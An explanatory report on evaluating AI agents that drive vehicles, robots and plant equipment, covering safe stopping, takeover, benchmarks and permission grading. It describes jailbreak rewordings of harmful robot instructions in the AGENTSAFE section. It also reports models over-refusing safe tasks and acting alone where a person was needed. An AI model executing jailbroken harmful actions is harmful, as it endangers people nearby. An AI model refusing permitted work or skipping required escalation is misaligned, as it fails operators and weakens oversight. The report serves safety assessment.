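# Assessing AI agents that control vehicles, robots and production equipment: permissions, safe stopping and human takeover

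## AI agents that operate machines

An AI agent is a system in which an AI model chooses actions towards a goal and software or machinery carries them out. Many agents work only with text, code and web pages. Others drive cars, move robots around factories or adjust temperatures in industrial processes, so a wrong action can injure somebody. Alt, Burns-Mill and Nelson, who are launching a research group on the safety of such systems, use the term "physical AI" for any device that has at least one actuator (a motor, valve or other part that turns a signal into movement or flow) and acts with a degree of autonomy. Their definition excludes AI that works only through people, such as a model that advises a plant operator to open a valve but isn't connected to the valve itself.

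Whether such a system is fit to work depends on much more than its model. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026), a survey from Xspark AI and four Chinese universities, treats trustworthiness as a property of the whole deployed system that no single component or benchmark score can establish. The easiest way to see why is to follow one instruction from the model to the motors.

### From an instruction to a movement

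Suppose a warehouse robot is told to move a full tote (a plastic carrying box) from a shelf to a trolley. A planner, often a large language model that also takes in images, spends seconds splitting the job into steps: drive to the shelf, find the tote, grip it, lift it. Each step goes to a motion policy, usually a neural network, which outputs target positions for the hands and body. Many times a second, a controller turns those positions into commands for the individual joints, and the actuators move. Sensors measure the result and send it back to the controller within milliseconds, so that it can correct a joint. The measurements also go back, more slowly, to the planner, which uses them to check whether the tote is in the gripper or on the floor.

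*KinetIQ*, a description by the British robot maker Humanoid of its own software, gives rates for each part of such a chain. The last column below is a calculation for a machine travelling at 1.5 metres per second, a brisk walking pace.

| Part of the chain | What it puts out | Time scale | Distance covered meanwhile at 1.5 m/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planner for one robot | The next step, as a goal in words | Seconds to minutes | 1.5 m for every second |
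| Vision-language-action model (a network that turns images and a worded goal into movements) | Target poses for hands and torso | 10 times a second | 15 cm |
| Whole-body controller | Joint commands | 50 times a second | 3 cm |
| Low-level motor loop | Corrections for impacts and disturbances | 1,000 times a second | 1.5 mm |

Humanoid's action model normally predicts movements in chunks that cover the next one to two seconds, and the robot carries out one chunk while the model computes the next. Humanoid does this partly because it sometimes runs the model in the cloud, where varying network delays would otherwise cause visible pauses in the motion. The drawback is that the model predicts each new chunk from a slightly outdated view of the scene. A robot built this way may also have up to two seconds of movement queued when the connection drops, so a control layer below the model has to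 determine whether the robot completes that movement or stops.

A safety controller sits at the lower end of the chain, between the motion controller and the actuators. It typically has its own sensors, such as a laser scanner near the floor, and its own line to the brakes or the motor power, so it can slow or stop the machine without waiting for the model. It carries out safety functions, which are machine functions whose failure would immediately raise the risk of injury, such as a speed limit near people or the interlock that keeps a press from closing while its guard is open. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* recommends that force and collision protection stay independent of the task model and that the model be unable to override it directly. The protection must also finish detecting and responding before the hazard becomes unrecoverable.

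A safety controller can keep a robot from running into a worker, but it has no information about whether the robot's task makes sense. It will let the robot carry the wrong part to the wrong press at a safe speed.

### A taxi, a tote robot and a plant

Waymo's cars carry passengers with nobody in the driver's seat. They provided 1,528,823 driverless rides in California in September 2026, or about 51,000 a day, according to data from the state's utilities regulator reported in *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026).

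AI models control nearly all of the driving in Waymo's cars, but the language model plays a limited part. According to Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025), a learned model fuses camera, lidar and radar data and generates trajectories for the car. A vision-language model, trained with Google's Gemini, adds hints about unusual scenes. For example, if a vehicle ahead is on fire, the hint is to turn round or take another route, even if the lane beside it is physically clear. The largest versions of these models are too big to run in a car, so Waymo trains smaller ones to reproduce their behaviour. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) also calls vision-language models "too slow for real-time control". Dmitri Dolgov, the company's co-chief executive, gave the example of an object that appears from behind a parked car; in Understanding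 AI's *Waymo and Tesla’s self-driving systems are more similar than people think* he adds that "milliseconds really matter".

In Waymo's cars, a separate onboard layer checks every proposed trajectory against physical limits and traffic law. Srikanth Thirumalai, who runs Waymo's onboard software, argued in Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026) that even the best models still hallucinate, so rivals who rely on a single end-to-end model take on risk. He has a commercial interest in that conclusion, but the engineering point seems right. But Waymo describes the checking layer as AI-based too, so it differs from the simple, separately engineered safety controller on a factory robot. Waymo does not report in its two posts how often the layer intervenes.

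The operating domain, not the models, determines where the service runs. It is the set of conditions (place, speed, weather, load, people present) for which somebody has assessed the system. Lambert (2026), in *Waymo adds nearly 250 square miles of robotaxi coverage in 5 cities*, describes an October 2026 expansion of the San Diego service north to La Jolla and the Los Angeles service south to Torrance. A street outside the boundary is off limits for passenger trips even if the software could handle it.

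Siemens recently tested Humanoid's HMND 01, a mobile robot with arms, at its electronics factory in Erlangen, Germany. *Bringing physical AI to the factory floor by deploying humanoids* (instrumentation.co.za, 2026) reports that the robot picked up totes, transported them and set them down for human operators. That article and Verdict's *Siemens trials Nvidia-powered humanoid robot for factory logistics* both report that it made 60 moves an hour, ran for over eight hours without a break, and succeeded in more than 90% of its attempts to pick up a container and put it down. At that pace, a success rate just above 90% would mean nearly six failures an hour, each of which a person or a machine would have to resolve.

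If the Erlangen robot ran a stack like the one in *KinetIQ*, AI models chose the next step and where the hands should go. This is a guess, because the rates above describe the company's general design. For the joints of the arms and torso, Humanoid uses conventional inverse kinematics, which calculates joint angles from a desired hand position. The company also puts hard constraints in this layer, because it is difficult to make a learned policy follow them reliably. For instance, when the robot grips a tote with both hands, it keeps the hands in a fixed position relative to each other so that the arms do not squeeze the tote too hard.

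Google divides the work in a similar way. *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* describes a reasoning model that plans the steps and calls low-level control interfaces provided by developers. A related model produces the movements on the robot itself. Its model card (Google DeepMind, 2026) states that testing concentrated on standing robots with two arms, and excludes the risks of mobile platforms from its scope. A factory that bolts such a robot to a moving base is therefore using it outside the conditions that the developer assessed, even if the arms perform exactly as before.

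In a process plant, the agent may never command an actuator directly. It changes setpoints, the target values that ordinary control loops then hold. In a hypothetical example of the textbook arrangement, the agent raises the target for a reactor from 180 °C to 185 °C. A conventional loop opens the steam valve until the reactor reaches that temperature and then corrects it every second or so, while a separate protection system cuts off the steam if the temperature crosses a fixed limit. How much the agent controls depends almost entirely on the range of setpoints it can choose from. It can only make small adjustments if it is limited to five degrees either way, but it is running the plant if it can use the whole range.

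These kinds of machine can also be connected. The Siemens product family used in the Erlangen trial includes interfaces between robots and programmable logic controllers, the industrial computers that operate presses, conveyors and valves. A robot's planner with access to such an interface could, in principle, start a machine that the robot's arm never touches.

### What changes when the output is motion

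The effect of a command to a machine depends on the physical state, meaning the measurable condition of the machine and its surroundings: positions, speeds, forces, temperatures, pressures, and where people are. "Drive forward two metres" is harmless in an empty aisle but dangerous when a worker has just stepped into it, and a braking command takes longer to stop a loaded robot than an empty one. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* calls this the action-consequence gap and concludes that nobody can judge from a command alone whether it is admissible. Filters built for chatbots are therefore a poor fit for commands such as "Close the press". *From bits to atoms* (Feng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) points out that an instruction with no harmful wording can still produce a hazardous movement, and that a text filter does not verify whether the movement respects the limits of the hardware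 or the room.

Many effects of physical actions are also permanent, such as a crushed hand or a ruined batch of chemicals, whereas a file deleted by a software agent often has a backup. Feng and colleagues call physical actions "typically irreversible", which seems too strong for a lot of factory work, since a robot that puts a tote on the wrong shelf can usually pick it up again. An action that carries little risk in itself may still leave the machine with no safe way to continue, such as halfway through a narrow gap with a load it cannot put down.

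A four-second delay only makes a chatbot's user wait, but it leaves a machine with a plan for conditions that have since changed. Feng and colleagues note that physical dynamics can amplify an error before any correction arrives, and *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* adds that a numerically correct command may be unsafe because it comes too late. Average response time is therefore of little use in a safety argument. Whether the machine brakes in time depends on the slowest responses, and those from cloud services tend to be much slower than the average.

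Finally, a machine can keep moving after the software controlling it stops. A car at 50 km/h covers almost 14 metres in the second after its software crashes. A raised arm can fall if the motors lose power and no brake holds it. If the agent in the plant above stopped, the control loop would keep heating towards the last setpoint it received, with nobody reassessing that setpoint. Cutting the power is not always safe either, because an abrupt stop can be hazardous when a robot is balancing or bearing a load. For a whole fleet, Alt and colleagues expect that shutting down or reconfiguring deployed robots may require physical visits to many warehouses, hospitals and homes.

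### Three controls on one invented robot

The calculations in later sections use a hypothetical machine with fixed specifications. It is a wheeled robot with an arm, and it carries parts to a press. It travels at up to 1.5 m/s along an aisle that workers also use. A cloud-hosted model plans its work, and a safety controller on the robot can slow or stop it without the network. Elite Robots (2026) markets mobile robots with arms for jobs that include loading and unloading machines.

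At full speed, the robot travels three metres if a plan arrives two seconds late. The cloud model therefore cannot be relied on to protect a worker in the aisle, however good it is. Protection has to come from controls around the model, and an assessor has to examine three of them: permissions, stopping and takeover. Permissions define what the agent may do alone, what it may do only with approval, and what it may not do at all. Stopping covers how the machine reaches a condition in which it can remain without unacceptable risk. Takeover is the transfer of control, or of a single decision, from the agent to a person, who may be beside the robot or in another building.

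Permissions, safe stopping and human takeover should be assessed together because each depends on the others. Permission to drive at 1.5 m/s without supervision is defensible only if the safety controller can stop the robot within the distance its scanner covers. If dust on the scanner shortens that distance, the permitted speed has to come down, even if the model has not changed. Permissions in turn determine how hard it is to stop safely. An arm that freezes inside a press can be crushed if the press can still close. If the agent may reach in only while an interlock holds the press open, a frozen arm just delays production.

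An approval rule works only if someone answers and the robot can wait. The robot can wait outside the press for someone to approve an unusual part, but it cannot wait for approval to brake. Takeover also requires the machine to stay safe while the person works out what is happening. If that takes five seconds, a robot at full speed travels 7.5 metres. A stop often creates a need for takeover, because a robot that has halted across the aisle will stay there until someone moves it or clears it to restart. That person cannot do so remotely if the robot stopped because the network they would use has failed.

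## Measuring changes in the physical world as well as task success

To find out whether permissions, stopping and takeover work, an assessor needs a record of what the machine did to its surroundings. Developers usually offer a benchmark score instead. A benchmark scores different models on the same fixed set of tasks. Benchmarks for embodied agents (agents with a real or simulated body) have mostly scored whether the task was complete at the end. *EmbodiSafety* (Cui, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) observes that developers largely measure progress by task success and pay much less attention to the physical safety of the models' decisions.

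A completion score doesn't measure how the agent completed the task. A robot that loads a press after brushing a worker's shoulder scores the same as one that waited for the worker to pass. All failures also score the same, whether the robot stopped outside the press with the part still in its gripper or dropped the part into the mechanism. Son, Kim and colleagues argue in *Subtle Risks, Critical Failures* that coarse success rates make it hard to diagnose why and where a model fails, and they test whether a model refuses unsafe commands separately from whether its plans are safe. The figures reported from the Erlangen trial have the same gap, since they measure the robot's productivity but not how close it came to people.

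### Four outcomes instead of two

The remedy is to score every trial on two points: whether the robot completed the task, and whether it broke a safety limit or a permission on the way. Suppose that the hypothetical robot from the previous section makes 200 trial runs to the press, with these results:

| | No violation | At least one violation | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task completed | 170 safe successes | 12 unsafe successes | 182 |
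| Task not completed | 15 safe failures | 3 unsafe failures | 18 |
| Total | 185 | 15 | 200 |

The robot completed the task in 182 of the 200 trials, a completion rate of 91%. It did so without any violation in 170 of the 200 trials, a safe-success rate of 85%. The gap of six percentage points consists of unsafe successes, trials in which the robot completed the task but committed a violation. These are included as successes in the completion rate. Overall, 15 of the 200 trials, or 7.5%, contain a violation.

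The table also shows that one in six failed runs involved a violation, compared with about one in fifteen completed runs. None of the three rates shows this difference. This robot is more dangerous when something goes wrong, so the assessor should closely examine how it stops.

A robot that stops mid-task with its arm inside the press, or with a heavy part hanging over the aisle, has left a hazard, so the trial should not count as a safe failure. The trial should run until the machine reaches a state in which it can safely remain, even if the agent has already reported that it cannot continue.

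### Hazards that appear during the task

*IS-Bench*, by Lu, Chen and colleagues, measures the safe-success rate on household tasks. It has 161 scenarios with 388 safety risks, all run in the physics simulator OmniGibson. A vision-language model sees the scene through five virtual cameras and picks one action at a time from a set of 18, such as opening a door or placing one object on top of another.

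A robot discovers some hazards only while it is working. In one task it has to put an apple on a plate, and it finds that the plate is stained only after opening the cupboard. If it puts the apple on the dirty plate and wipes the plate afterwards, a check of the end state would still pass it, because the apple ends up on a clean plate. Lu and colleagues avoid this by tying each safety condition to a risky step. For example, the stains must be gone before the apple touches the plate, and if the robot turns on a stove, it must turn it off later. About a quarter of the conditions must hold before a step, and the rest require an action after one. A run counts as a safe success only if the robot reaches the goal and meets every condition that its own actions triggered.

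The team tested 16 models. When the prompt contained only a general reminder to consider hazards, GPT-4o completed 81.3% of the tasks but only 33.8% safely, so well over half of its completed tasks were unsafe successes. Gemini 2.5 Pro had the best safe-success rate, at 42.5%. Both models are now old, but the effect of changing the prompt is still instructive. The last column here is the difference between the first two:

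| Prompt given to GPT-4o | Completed | Completed safely | Unsafe successes |
|---|---|---|---|
| General reminder about hazards | 81.3% | 33.8% | 47.5% |
| Instruction to list the hazards before planning | 53.8% | 33.8% | 20.0% |
| Exact safety conditions for the task | 76.3% | 67.5% | 8.8% |

Listing the hazards first cut GPT-4o's unsafe successes by more than half, but the model finished fewer tasks overall and its safe-success rate did not rise. The same prompt raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's safe-success rate from 42.5% to 52.5%. GPT-4o's safe successes doubled only when the prompt stated the conditions explicitly.

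Lu and colleagues conclude that the models' main weakness is failing to notice hazards, since the stronger ones follow safety conditions well once they have them. That is fairly encouraging for factories, where an engineer can write the known hazards of a press into the agent's instructions, but it doesn't help with hazards that nobody wrote down. Even when given the exact conditions, GPT-4o still violated at least one of them in about one in nine of the tasks it completed.

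The simulated homes also change only through the agent's own actions, as Lu and colleagues acknowledge, so the benchmark has no equivalent of a worker stepping into the aisle.

### Instructions that are dangerous in themselves

The tasks in IS-Bench are all harmless in intent, whereas *AGENTSAFE* (Liu, Ying and colleagues, 2025) tests hazardous instructions, such as "poison the person's drink" or "set fire to the curtains". The team wrote 1,350 hazardous tasks for 45 scenarios in AI2-THOR, a simulator of household rooms. They then reworded the tasks with six jailbreak methods, which are ways of phrasing a request so that it gets past a model's safety training, and tested five models on the resulting 8,100 instructions. The version presented under the same title at the CVPR computer-vision conference in 2026 has 9,900 instructions and covers nine models and two further agent designs. Like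 IS-Bench, both versions tested agents only in simulation.

The scoring records whether the model identified the objects in the scene, whether it refused or produced a plan, and whether the simulator could carry out the plan. According to the supplement to *AGENTSAFE*, Step-v1-8k identified about 87% of the objects correctly when it received reworded instructions to harm people. It refused at most 6% of those instructions under any of the six methods, but carried out only 2% to 29% of them. Most of the instructions therefore failed for reasons other than refusal, such as an incomplete plan or an action that the simulator did not support.

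Claude Opus 4 refused 98% of the human-harm instructions that used persuasion techniques, and carried out none. When the instructions were in cipher, it refused none and again carried out none, presumably because it never turned the cipher into a plan. The harm rate was zero in both cases, but only the refusals are evidence of a safeguard, because a model that was better at deciphering might have carried out the instructions.

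The most alarming result in the supplement is that GPT-5 mini carried out 90% of the instructions that the researchers had translated into other languages. The rate was exactly 90.00% for harm to people, to the environment and to the robot itself, with no refusals in any of the three groups. This coincidence could come from a fault in the scoring, so somebody should reproduce the result before relying on it.

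Refusal rates are low on another benchmark too. The survey *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) reports that agents rejected only 5–10% of hazardous instructions in SafeAgentBench, a 2024 set of 750 household tasks that also runs in AI2-THOR.

IS-Bench and AGENTSAFE seem to disagree about where agents fail, but much of the conflict comes from how AGENTSAFE measures perception. Lu and colleagues found that agents often fail to notice hazards. *Vision-Language-Action Safety* (2026), another survey, takes the AGENTSAFE results to show that many agents perceive hazards but fail to plan safely around them. However, AGENTSAFE's perception scores measure whether a model identifies objects, and a model can correctly identify a knife and a child without recognising that the blade points at the child.

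### Continuing, recovering or calling a person

Most dangerous moments in a factory arise during legitimate work, so scoring only whether a model obeys or refuses is too coarse. Cui and colleagues score which of six responses the model chooses. It can proceed, refuse a harmful goal, ask a clarifying question, or proceed under explicit safety constraints. In tasks that show a sequence of events, it can also recover from a failure or escalate to a person. If the hypothetical robot drops a part in an empty aisle, it can probably pick it up and continue. If the part jams the guard of the press, the robot should call somebody. Recovery is the right answer only if the failure has caused no irreversible harm and the robot has a workable remedy. The robot must also verify the outcome before it resumes normal work.

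EmbodiSafety contains 1,632 tasks based on 844 visual scenarios in homes, workplaces, industrial sites and public places. Of the tasks, 1,092 show a single image and 540 show a sequence of two to eight frames. Cui and colleagues produced the scenes with a video generator because real accidents are rare in recorded robot data and dangerous to stage. The model being tested looks at the images and writes what the robot should do next, but no real or simulated robot moves.

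An answer counts as a complete decision only if the model chose the right response, identified the right hazard and proposed a workable action. Among 16 models, Claude Opus 5.5 did best, with 56.1% on single images and 61.5% on sequences. GPT-6 Astra scored 55.8% and 57.2%. Gemini 2.5 Pro, which had led on IS-Bench, scored 40.8% and 37.0%, so the newest models seem to have improved.

On the sequences, Claude Opus 5.5 told the robot simply to proceed in 3.4% of the cases that called for a refusal, a question, a constraint or a person. It was far more often too cautious, holding back 42.1% of the tasks that were safe to continue. The headline score of 61.5% combines these two errors, which have very different consequences, so the remaining 38.5% is not the share of decisions that would hurt somebody.

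The benchmark also shows that a model can recognise a hazard and still handle it badly. In sequences that called for constraints, GPT-6 Astra proposed inadequate handling in 27.1% of the cases where it had picked the right response and identified the right hazard. Models also made opposite errors when deciding whether to recover alone or call a person. Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, an open model, chose to recover by itself in 84.9% of the cases that required a person. Claude Opus 5.5 called a person in 22.2% of the cases that the robot could have resolved. When Cui and colleagues trained a small model on 40,000 safety examples, it stopped attempting recovery where a person was necessary, but its rate of unnecessary calls for help rose from 7.1% to 55.6%.

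Some of the scoring seems too lenient for heavy machinery. A response passes the constraints check if it covers at least half of the constraints in the reference answer. If those for a press were "keep the guard interlock active" and "move slowly", a model that mentioned only the speed could pass. The images also affect the score less than one might expect. On the single-image tasks, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 32.3% from the instruction alone and 50.3% with the image. Much of its score therefore reflects problems typical of the task rather than those in the particular scene.

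### What instruments should record

In a simulator, the scoring program can read the true state of everything. IS-Bench, for example, checks whether a stove is off by looking up a variable. In a factory, evaluators have to measure quantities such as the distance between a gripper and a worker's hand. They must set the limits for each quantity before the trials begin, because otherwise they may be tempted to adjust the limits until failing runs pass.

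For the press robot and the process plant described earlier, the log should contain at least the following:

| Quantity | What to record |
|---|---|
| Minimum distance to people | The closest approach of the robot or its load to any part of a person, with the speed at that moment |
| Speed | The speed of the base and of the moving arm, since the two can add up |
| Force | The peak and duration of each contact, and the gripping force on the part |
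| Energy | The energy of moving masses, and stored energy in raised loads, springs or pressurised lines |
| Temperature | The highest and lowest values where the hazard is, not just at a convenient sensor |
| Time outside limits | The total time and the longest single stretch |
| Irreversible changes | Every broken part, spill, deformation, injury or spoiled batch, with a description |

These quantities have to be timestamped by the same clock, because several of them mean little alone. A distance of 30 centimetres is unremarkable when the robot is standing still but alarming when it is travelling at its full speed of 1.5 m/s. Speed matters so much because kinetic energy is half the mass times the square of the speed. If the loaded robot weighs 200 kilograms, it carries 225 joules at full speed but only 25 joules at 0.5 m/s.

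Readings also have to be logged often enough. If the robot and a worker approach each other at 1.5 m/s each, the gap shrinks by 30 centimetres between readings taken a tenth of a second apart, and the recorded minimum may be considerably larger than the true one. A contact force can peak and fade within a few milliseconds, so it needs much faster sampling than a reactor temperature.

The instruments must be independent of the agent. If the agent nearly hits a person because its cameras missed them behind a pallet, its own log won't show the near miss. A camera or laser tracker mounted above the aisle would record it. The log on the agent's computer also ends if that computer crashes, which is when the assessor most needs to know where the robot went. A language model's summary of its own run is generated text, so it doesn't count as a measurement.

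Some measurements are more independent of the agent than others. The robot's safety scanner works without the AI model, so it provides better evidence than the planner's cameras. But a dirty scanner weakens both the protection and the record of its failure, so a second measurement from a sensor off the robot is useful during tests. The press's controller can provide another by recording when the guard opened and whether the interlock held. The agent should not be able to edit or delete any of these records.

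### Averages and robots that refuse everything

An average can almost hide a serious event. If a robot keeps two metres from people in 199 trials and hits somebody in the last one, the average minimum distance is 1.99 metres. A reactor that spends 57 minutes at 180 °C and three minutes at 220 °C has an average temperature of 182 °C, which might be within its limits even if the batch is not fit to sell. The assessor should report the worst value, the spread of values and the time outside limits, and describe each unsafe trial separately.

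The violation rate has the same weakness. A robot that came two centimetres too close to a stationary worker in 15 of 200 trials would score 7.5%, and so would one that did this 14 times and crushed a hand once. The safe-success rate in IS-Bench doesn't reflect severity either, since serving food on a stained plate and leaving a burner on each reduce the agent's count of safe successes by one. Evaluators can give violations different weights and add them up, but then enough smooth runs can offset an injury. It's better to keep severe events out of the sum and let a single one block the release.

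The choice of trials can also lower the measured violation rate. Suppose a person was in the aisle in only 30 of the 200 runs, and all 15 violations happened in those runs. The robot then broke a limit in half of its encounters with people. At a site with more foot traffic than the test, the overall rate would be higher than 7.5%.

Refusal distorts the result in the other direction. A robot that never leaves its charging station would fail all 200 trials safely. Its violation rate and safe-success rate would both be zero, so a report has to give the two rates together. In EmbodiSafety, the small robotics model RoboBrain2.0-3B came close to this. It accepted only 0.4% of the harmful goals on single images, but it also held back 96.2% of the tasks that could safely proceed and made complete decisions in 5.3% of cases.

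A metric that counts only the hazards an agent triggers has a similar flaw, because an agent that rarely reaches a risky step has few chances to do it wrongly. In IS-Bench, when the prompt stated the exact conditions that had to hold before a risky step, Qwen2.5-VL-32B met every triggered condition but completed only 1.8% of the tasks.

Constant refusal is not reliably safe once a machine is in motion. If a robot refuses the next step while holding a part above the press, the part still has to go somewhere, and someone may have to enter the danger zone to take it. Unnecessary calls for help can also make the person who answers them less attentive over time.

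### What a benchmark can contribute

Benchmarks are still useful, mainly because they are cheap and repeatable. Lu and colleagues could test 16 models with three prompts in the same kitchen, with the same oil bottle on the stove, and change one thing at a time. This let them distinguish failures to notice hazards from failures to follow rules. No factory could set up the same near-accident hundreds of times with real people. Benchmarks are a good way to discard weak models early and to check whether a new version has become worse at something the old one did well.

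However, the scores do not carry over to a particular machine. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* finds that embodied benchmarks are still concentrated in household simulators. In IS-Bench, the model places a part by selecting a ready-made skill by name, so the benchmark scores the choice of step but not the force or speed of the movement. The three benchmarks above count completed tasks, plans, refusals and written decisions, and their metrics do not include distance or force. An assessor can reject a model because of a poor score, but a good score only justifies starting physical tests.

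Some evaluations use real hardware. Developments Today's *AGIBOT World Challenge 2026* describes a contest at a robotics conference in Vienna that drew 526 teams from 27 countries. The contest combined automated online scoring with a final in which physical robots performed real tasks. Real friction, sensor noise and delays make such a final much harder to pass with a policy that only works in simulation. The final also provides evidence about safety if the organisers log what the robots did to their surroundings and publish the violations along with the rankings.

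China's first industry standard for embodied AI, YD/T 6770—2026, covers this broader kind of testing and took effect on June 1, 2026. Science and Technology Daily's *Landmark Yardstick for Embodied AI Released* (2026) lists the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology and more than 40 other organisations as its drafters. In *具身智能领域首份行业标准发布*, a report for the People's Daily, Liu (2026) writes that the standard sets out how to prepare the test environment, build the task library, run the tests and calculate the metrics, both in simulation and in real environments.

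The tests cover basic abilities, reasoning, and the full loop from perception to action and back. Wang and Sun (2026), in *具身智能领域首个行业标准正式发布*, list four methods: static simulation, dynamic simulation, tests in real environments, and combinations of these. The drafters have also built a library of more than 10,000 test tasks of 300 types from industry, homes, retail and logistics, a wider range of settings than the household benchmarks offer. A common method should make it harder for suppliers to choose their own tests to make their products look good.

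Safety standards are being developed separately. TechNode's *China releases first national standard framework for humanoid robots and embodied AI* (2026) reports that the framework includes safety and ethics among its areas. Yin Chengxin of the responsible standards committee said in an interview with Yang (2026) that the committee had presented its progress in July 2026 on researching a safety framework, which is to cover robots from development to retirement. In the meantime, a result under YD/T 6770 can help a buyer choose between robots, but the buyer still has to measure distances and forces on the floor where the robot will work.

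## Deciding which actions the agent may take alone

An assessor can count a trial as a permission violation only if the permissions were written down before the trial. Each action, in a stated context, gets one of three grades: the agent may take it alone, may take it only with approval, or may not take it at all. The assessor lists every action the agent can cause, works out how each could do harm, rates that harm, assigns a grade, and states when the grade lapses.

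### Listing what the agent can cause

The list should start with every command, setting and message that the agent's software can send. A supplier would probably say that the hypothetical robot carries parts to a press and loads them. That description leaves out the planner's network connection to the press controller, which accepts commands to start a stroke, change the pressing force and reset the interlock after a fault.

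The list of actions should also include indirect ones, such as opening a steam valve by raising a reactor's setpoint. Messages to people count as actions, because a technician who is told "press is off" may reach into the press. Doing nothing counts when the robot is holding a heavy part over somebody's workplace. Writing to long-term memory counts as well, because a wrong entry such as "the guard sensor gives false alarms" can distort every later job. An article on embodied AI on the legal site Mondaq advises against letting an agent automatically store facts about permissions or equipment status that rest only on a model's inference.

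Each action on the list needs a range, because a two-degree setpoint correction and a forty-degree jump should be graded differently. If the agent can write its own programs for the press controller, its possible actions can't all be listed, so the assessor should insist on a fixed set of commands with limits before grading anything.

An assessment should cover the physical actions an agent may take as well as the software tools it may use. The Mondaq article distinguishes permission to use a tool from permission to carry out a physical action on a given object at a given time and place. For example, an industrial agent may be allowed to draw up new production settings but not to apply them straight away.

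### From commands to accidents

Hazard analysis is the systematic search for ways a system can injure people or damage things. In one common method, failure mode and effects analysis, engineers work out what happens when each component fails. This method misses many of the hazards of an AI agent, because the planner can start a press at the wrong moment even when the planner, the network and the press all work as designed.

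System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) is a four-step method that treats accidents as failures of control, whether or not a component broke. Nancy Leveson of MIT developed it, and she and John Thomas describe it in their *STPA Handbook* (2018).

Analysts begin with the losses they want to prevent, such as a crushed hand, and the hazards that can lead to them. A hazard is a state of the system that produces a loss if other conditions are bad enough, for instance a press being able to close while somebody's hand is inside.

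The team then draws the control structure, which shows who or what sends each command and what feedback comes back. In this example, the planner sends the start command to the press controller and receives the signals "guard closed" and "stroke finished". The robot's safety controller can brake the wheels and the arm, but it is not connected to the press. The diagram is worth drawing even if the team does nothing else, because it shows that the device everybody relies on to protect people cannot stop the most dangerous machine in the cell.

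In the third step, the analysts take every command and consider four ways in which it could be unsafe. For the start command, the result might look like this:

| Way the command can go wrong | Example at the press |
|---|---|
| The agent gives it when it should not | The press closes on a technician's hand |
| The agent does not give it when it should | The part waits in the press, which costs time but hurts nobody |
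| The agent gives it too early, too late or out of order | The press closes before the robot's arm has withdrawn |
| The command ends too soon or lasts too long | The stroke stops halfway, and somebody reaches in to free the part |

The last step is to work out why each unsafe command might occur. The planner might be using a camera image that is two seconds old, or a "guard closed" signal from the previous stroke. The network might deliver a correct command late, after a worker has opened the guard. These scenarios lead to requirements. For example, the press controller must accept a start command only while its own sensors show that the guard is closed and the arm is outside the press.

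STPA does not produce probabilities, which makes it hard to use for choosing between two acceptable designs. This matters less for an AI agent, because nobody has a credible figure for how often a given planner will start a press at the wrong moment. A bigger weakness is that the result depends on who takes part in the analysis. For example, a team without a press operator will probably miss the case where a stroke stops halfway.

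### Rating the harm

The assessor rates each unsafe command on severity, reversibility, time to harm and the chance of detection. Severity is the worst credible injury or damage. Reversibility is whether anyone can restore the earlier state and at what cost. Mondaq's *从《智能体新规》看AI智能体的风险防范与合规治理（上）* reports that Singapore's media and technology regulator lists reversibility among the risk factors in its January 2026 framework for AI agents and recommends human approval for irreversible operations.

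Time to harm is the interval between the start of a dangerous deviation and the moment when nobody can prevent injury or damage any more. Suppose the robot fails to slow down for a worker three metres ahead, and its brakes can slow it by 1.5 metres per second every second. At full speed it needs 0.75 metres to stop. It can therefore travel 2.25 metres, which takes 1.5 seconds, before a collision becomes unavoidable. If the worker is walking towards the robot, the interval is much shorter:

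| Robot's speed | Worker standing 3 m ahead | Worker 3 m ahead, approaching at 1.5 m/s |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 m/s | 9.9 s | 1.5 s |
| 1.5 m/s | 1.5 s | 0.25 s |

The system must detect the worker and send the brake command within these intervals. The calculation is pessimistic in one respect, because a worker who sees the robot will usually stop walking.

Operators in a process plant can have far longer to correct an agent's mistake. For example, a reactor might normally run at 180 °C, with damage beginning at 210 °C. If an agent wrongly sets the target to 220 °C and the contents heat up by two degrees a minute, an operator has about 15 minutes to notice and correct the target.

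The chance of detection is the chance that someone or something other than the agent notices the deviation before it causes harm. A slightly wrong press force, for example, may leave hairline cracks that nobody finds until the parts break in use.

Risk scores often include likelihood, too. For an AI agent, it's safer to assume that every command on the list will be wrong at some point and to grade each one by what happens then. A good test record can lower the expected number of wrong commands, but when one occurs, a worker in the aisle still has no more time to react.

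The ratings should not be multiplied together. Analysts using failure mode and effects analysis long did this, scoring severity, likelihood and difficulty of detection from 1 to 10 and multiplying the three scores. If a crushed hand scores 10, 2 and 2, its total is 40, while a scratched part that scores 4, 4 and 4 gets 64 and is dealt with first. The American and German car industries dropped the multiplied score from their joint handbook in 2019.

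### Assigning the grades

Applying a few rules in order works better than using a formula. Any action that weakens or removes a safety function, or that would let the agent change its own permissions or records, is assigned "not at all", whatever its other ratings. If an action could seriously injure someone faster than a person can react, the agent may take it only where protection independent of the model acts before the harm would occur. Approval is for actions that can safely wait and that a person can judge from the information available. The agent may take all other actions alone, within the stated range.

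For the press robot, the grades might be:

| Action and context | Worst credible harm | Time to harm | Chance of noticing in time | Grade | Grade lapses when |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading a camera | Loss of privacy, hard to undo | Usually long | Low | Alone | Somebody points the camera at a new area |
| Driving at 0.3 m/s in an empty aisle | A bruise, which heals | 1.5 s or more if a worker appears 3 m away | High with a clean scanner | Alone | A person enters, or the scanner reports dirt or a fault |
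| Driving at 1.5 m/s among workers | Broken bones, possibly permanent damage | 0.25 s or less | High in the open, low near stacked pallets | Not at all | Only after a new assessment |
| Changing the press force within the tool's rating | Broken tool or cracked parts, irreversible | One stroke | Low for cracks | With approval | The batch ends or somebody changes the tool |
| Resetting an interlock | Crushed hand, permanent | Half a second after the press starts | Low, since the robot cannot see the whole press | Not at all | Never |
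| Disabling a guard | Crushed hand, permanent | Half a second after the press starts | Low | Not at all | Never |

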